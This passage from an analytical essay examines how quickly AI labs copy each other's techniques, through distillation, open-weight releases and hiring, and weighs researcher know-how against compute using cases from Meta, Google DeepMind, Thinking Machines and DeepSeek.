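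In 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of its own code after only their initial training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. If he is right, neither study measured the kind of training that produced most of those gains. That training also uses a lot of compute, so the gains don't show that ideas alone made the difference.

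*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. If the acceleration is real, more compute, better text or a new method could each have caused it, and we can't tell which from prediction error alone.

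## What happened when techniques spread and researchers moved

Cases in which one lab copied another's technique or hired away its staff give more direct evidence than comparisons of finished models, which can't show how long a secret lasts or what a researcher brings to a new employer.

### How quickly rivals copied three results

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition at the end of 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until July 2021. In those roughly seven months, Epoch AI recounts, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it from the public outline of the design, without knowing the exact architecture, training objective or training tricks. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only half the compute.

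OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Cases from 2026 are harder to find because the leading labs now describe so few of their techniques. The nearest thing to one is a model matching a rival's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Zhipu may have used quite different methods, and the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

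| Original | Follower | Time after the original's announcement or release | How close the follower came |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | about 7 months | 80% accuracy against 90% |
| o1 | DeepSeek R1 | just over 4 months | similar scores on mathematics and coding |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | same overall score, methods unknown |

A rival may understand a technique long before it has a product to release, so these times don't measure how long the secrets lasted. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic got reasoning to work about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, five months after the announcement. If the rumour is right, the secret lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic spent most of the five months on development.

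OpenAI's lead also began before it announced o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later press accounts described as the forerunner of o1. Measured from that report, OpenAI's lead over R1 was about 14 months.

The three cases are also a biased sample, because each began with a result that a lab had made public. If a lab has had a better way to filter its training text since 2023 and has never mentioned it, nobody outside the lab can measure how long it has stayed secret.

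### How techniques travel

Announcing a result reveals that it is possible, as Wiener said of the atomic bomb. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954.

Gossip and job interviews can pass on pieces of a recipe, while know-how and judgment mostly travel with researchers who change jobs.

Papers and open-weight models reveal more of the design, and large labs learn from them as well as small ones. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* relays a Financial Times report that some people at Meta compared parts of Muse Spark to DeepSeek's latest model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a version with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta released the weights of this version in October 2026,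 six months after the original Muse Spark came out, so competitors could study it too.

Distillation lets a lab copy what a model can do without learning how its maker trained it. After training on about 4 billion word-pieces of R1's output, Qwen models picked up much of R1's ability. On a graduate-level science test where guessing gets about 25%, R1 scored 72%, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 34%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion word-pieces this way.

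Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A follower can't overtake the leader just by imitating the leader's model, and the leader can keep its best models private. The follower probably also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings.

Labs that follow the leaders also still do a lot of their own research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying were easy, so knowing what a leading lab has achieved evidently leaves them with a lot to work out.

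### The open-weight lag

The speed of copying should also affect how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

To get these figures, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The test is lenient toward open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the time. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

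Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at about seven months in September 2026 for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October for hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private benchmarks that developers can't prepare for. Interconnects points out that public indexes also test models in simple standard set-ups, not in the coding tools that labs train them to use.

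None of these figures separates the effect of ideas from the effect of compute, because open-weight developers usually have fewer chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so those two companies would probably still be behind even if every lab knew every method.

Comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how hard it is to tell how much of the lag comes from ideas and how much from compute. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold efficiency gain per year, six months of general progress would account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of nearly six unexplained. Moonshot may have found better methods, trained on the outputs of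 stronger models, or tuned Kimi to the public benchmarks. The compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may also be too high.

The length of the lag doesn't establish how quickly secrets leak. A follower can catch up through distillation while the method stays secret, or stay behind for lack of chips even after the method leaks. The figures make it unlikely that secret methods put the closed models now on sale several years ahead, but they can't rule this out for models that labs haven't released.

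### What publishing a technique changes

Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes training 20% more efficient, and rivals would find it in five months anyway. Publishing it today gives them that technique at most five months sooner.

It speeds up the field as a whole by much less. At Amodei's rate, a 20% gain equals about seven weeks of ordinary progress, so for five months the rivals are seven weeks ahead of where they would have been, and then the difference disappears. Ideas that build on the method may also come sooner, but by no more than five months, unless the early success attracts money or chips that nobody would otherwise have provided.

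The effect on a single lab is less smooth, because labs train their largest models in separate runs. If a rival starts a large run every six months, publication usually lets it use the method one run earlier, bringing the improvement forward by six months. One time in six, the rival would have found the method before its next run anyway and publication changes nothing, so the average is still five months.

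A lab further behind might have needed a year to find the method. Publication would save that lab a year on this technique and bring it closer to the leaders, but it wouldn't move the frontier forward by a year.

It is hard to know that rivals need five months. All the copying times above start from a public result, which showed followers, among other things, that the result was possible. A researcher who says nothing withholds that hint too. The four months between o1 and R1 are therefore probably too short an estimate for an unannounced finding, unless other labs are already working on it.

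### Meta before and after its hiring

Meta tried to return to the frontier by hiring from the labs ahead of it. It had released Llama 4 in April 2025 to poor reviews. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. According to tportal's *Meta predstavila svoj dosad 'najmoćniji AI model'*, Meta then recruited more than 50 people from leading AI organisations, some with nine-figure offers, before it froze hiring and split the group into smaller teams.

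Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did better. On Epoch AI's index, it was about one point behind GPT-5.4. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index and came third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). That score was for a version only Meta's partners could use. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so the rank is a safer comparison than the ten-point rise since April.

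Benchmarks may overstate how capable Meta's models are. Muse Spark did worse on tests of long practical tasks, and Meta employees who tried it for programming still preferred Claude, according to Mint. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called a newer model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model", which suggests that he didn't consider Muse Spark a frontier model.

Meta should have improved about as fast as its new researchers could rebuild its methods if their knowledge made the difference, but only after its new data centres opened if compute did. Its models did improve within a year, but it had added both researchers and compute. Its capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and Meta (2026) expects $135–145 billion for 2026. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly twice as much as a year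 earlier. These sums also pay for the computers behind Facebook and Instagram, and a data centre that Meta started building in 2026 can't have trained a model released that April.

The best evidence that Meta's methods improved is its own *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Meta reports there that it spent nine months rebuilding its initial training and now needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick needed for the same ability. At Amodei's rate, ordinary progress in the year between the two models would account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.5 equals about eight months of progress, so Llama 4's methods may have been at least that far out of date. However, Meta based the claim on a series of small models, and no outsider has checked it.

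Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that the new hires brought the methods from their old labs. They may have taken some of them from public work, as the comparison with DeepSeek suggests. Some insiders also told the Financial Times that Muse Spark, which Wang had described as built from scratch, relies on code and data from Llama 4.

Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, so part of its higher score comes from a concept that OpenAI had made public 19 months earlier. OpenAI's models give a rough idea of how much reasoning can add. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, and two days later o3, which does. They scored 138 and 147 on Epoch AI's index. The models differ in other ways too, but the difference of nine or ten points is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026.

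Meta might also have recovered with its old staff. Llama 3 had come close to the best closed models in 2024, so Llama 4 was an unusually bad result for a company with so many chips. After a result like that, the next one will probably be better whatever the company changes.

The hiring could have been worth the money even if it explains only a small part of the recovery. If the 50 recruits cost $25 million a year each, the total would be $1.25 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's capital spending for 2026. They would repay their cost if they made the chips that Meta uses for AI research just slightly more productive.

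Meta had trouble keeping staff. Although it recruited heavily in 2025, it hired only three researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7, according to the Zeki figures that Nolan reports. Tim Hughes, who had run data-centre construction at Meta, was among several well-known people who joined Anthropic in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

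### Google DeepMind's departures and delays

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it lost prominent researchers but kept its compute. Google designs its own chips and runs one of the largest cloud businesses. If compute determined a lab's position, DeepMind should have stayed near the front regardless of who left, but if a few exceptional people did, its models should have fallen behind.

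DeepMind did fall behind. Its Gemini 3 model had led the field in late 2025 and worried OpenAI enough to declare an internal emergency. But Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that by August 2026 Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, and United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved it.

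Gemini's problems started before the best-known departures. Engineers at DeepMind traced the delays to the summer of 2025, when Google was concentrating on search and chat and gave too little priority to programming. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the Character.AI deal that had brought him back to Google. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left in August to start a company with three colleagues. Jumper's departure is an unlikely cause of the problems in any case, because he was best known for his work on proteins.

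DeepMind's decline caused some of the departures. Frustration at being behind was one of the reasons staff gave Nolan. Anthropic was already ahead when Jumper joined: Claude Fable 5 had the top score in yaroslavvb's data of June 17, and 新智元 dates Jumper's announcement to June 19. When researchers move to the leading lab, a simple count will show that labs with more star recruits have better models, even if the recruits have contributed nothing yet.

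Zeki's figures also overstate the loss of expertise. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 19.2% specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki counts this as a net loss, but DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures, about 19 of these specialists left and 31 joined. The new specialists may be less experienced, which these figures don't measure.

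DeepMind's year is fairly good evidence that a huge supply of compute isn't enough to keep a lab in first place. If its engineers are right, DeepMind fell behind because it chose badly where to apply its people and chips. Making that choice well is close to research judgment, but it required no secret, since anyone could see that rivals were selling programming tools. The field didn't slow down when Google fell behind, because other labs kept improving.

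Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, with restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Google had begun training Gemini 4 by August, so Shazeer and Dean may have shaped it before they left. It may therefore not be a good test of whether DeepMind can manage without them.

### Thinking Machines and DeepSeek

Thinking Machines Lab, Andrew Tulloch's former company, has lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to 新智元. The latest was Lilian Weng, who resigned on July 27, 2026, saying she was exhausted and her health was suffering. Two days later she was reported to be leading OpenAI's research on AI systems that improve themselves.

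If an AI start-up's value lies in its founders' know-how and judgment, these losses should have hurt Thinking Machines badly. If compute matters most, they should have made less difference, since a company with far fewer chips than OpenAI would have struggled to match it anyway. Thinking Machines would have found it hard to catch the leading labs in either case, so we couldn't tell from a failure to do so which view is right. The company had also released no frontier model before its founders began to leave, so there is no earlier result to compare with later ones. The departures do show that larger labs wanted these people.

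DeepSeek is a more informative case. It had much less compute than the American labs, and it didn't recruit stars from them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in his July 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from abroad. He thought that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China but that DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself. Early-career researchers there earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

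DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 within months, which is surprising if compute decides everything or if a lab needs the most expensive researchers. DeepSeek's researchers could have been better than their low pay suggests, since they may have had fewer offers from abroad or cared more about the work. Either way, DeepSeek's success counts against using pay to measure how good a lab's ideas are.

R1's success should also be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach was possible and DeepSeek may have trained on other labs' outputs. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models became useful for many programming tasks only with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. By that standard, the followers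 were much further behind than the benchmarks suggested.

DeepSeek's progress over the following year is harder to explain by compute. Its V3 model of December 2024 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, and V3.2, released a year later, scored 146. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 used only about 27% more training compute than V3. OpenAI's best score rose by about 11 points over almost the same period. Reasoning probably accounts for much of DeepSeek's gain. The compute figures leave out DeepSeek's experiments and any computing that other labs did to produce text it trained on. Even so, a small team with nearly constant training compute made one of the largest improvements of the year, mostly by developing an idea that another lab had announced.

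V3.2 was still seven points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out about two weeks earlier. DeepSeek's next large model, V4 Pro, took more than twice as much compute to train.
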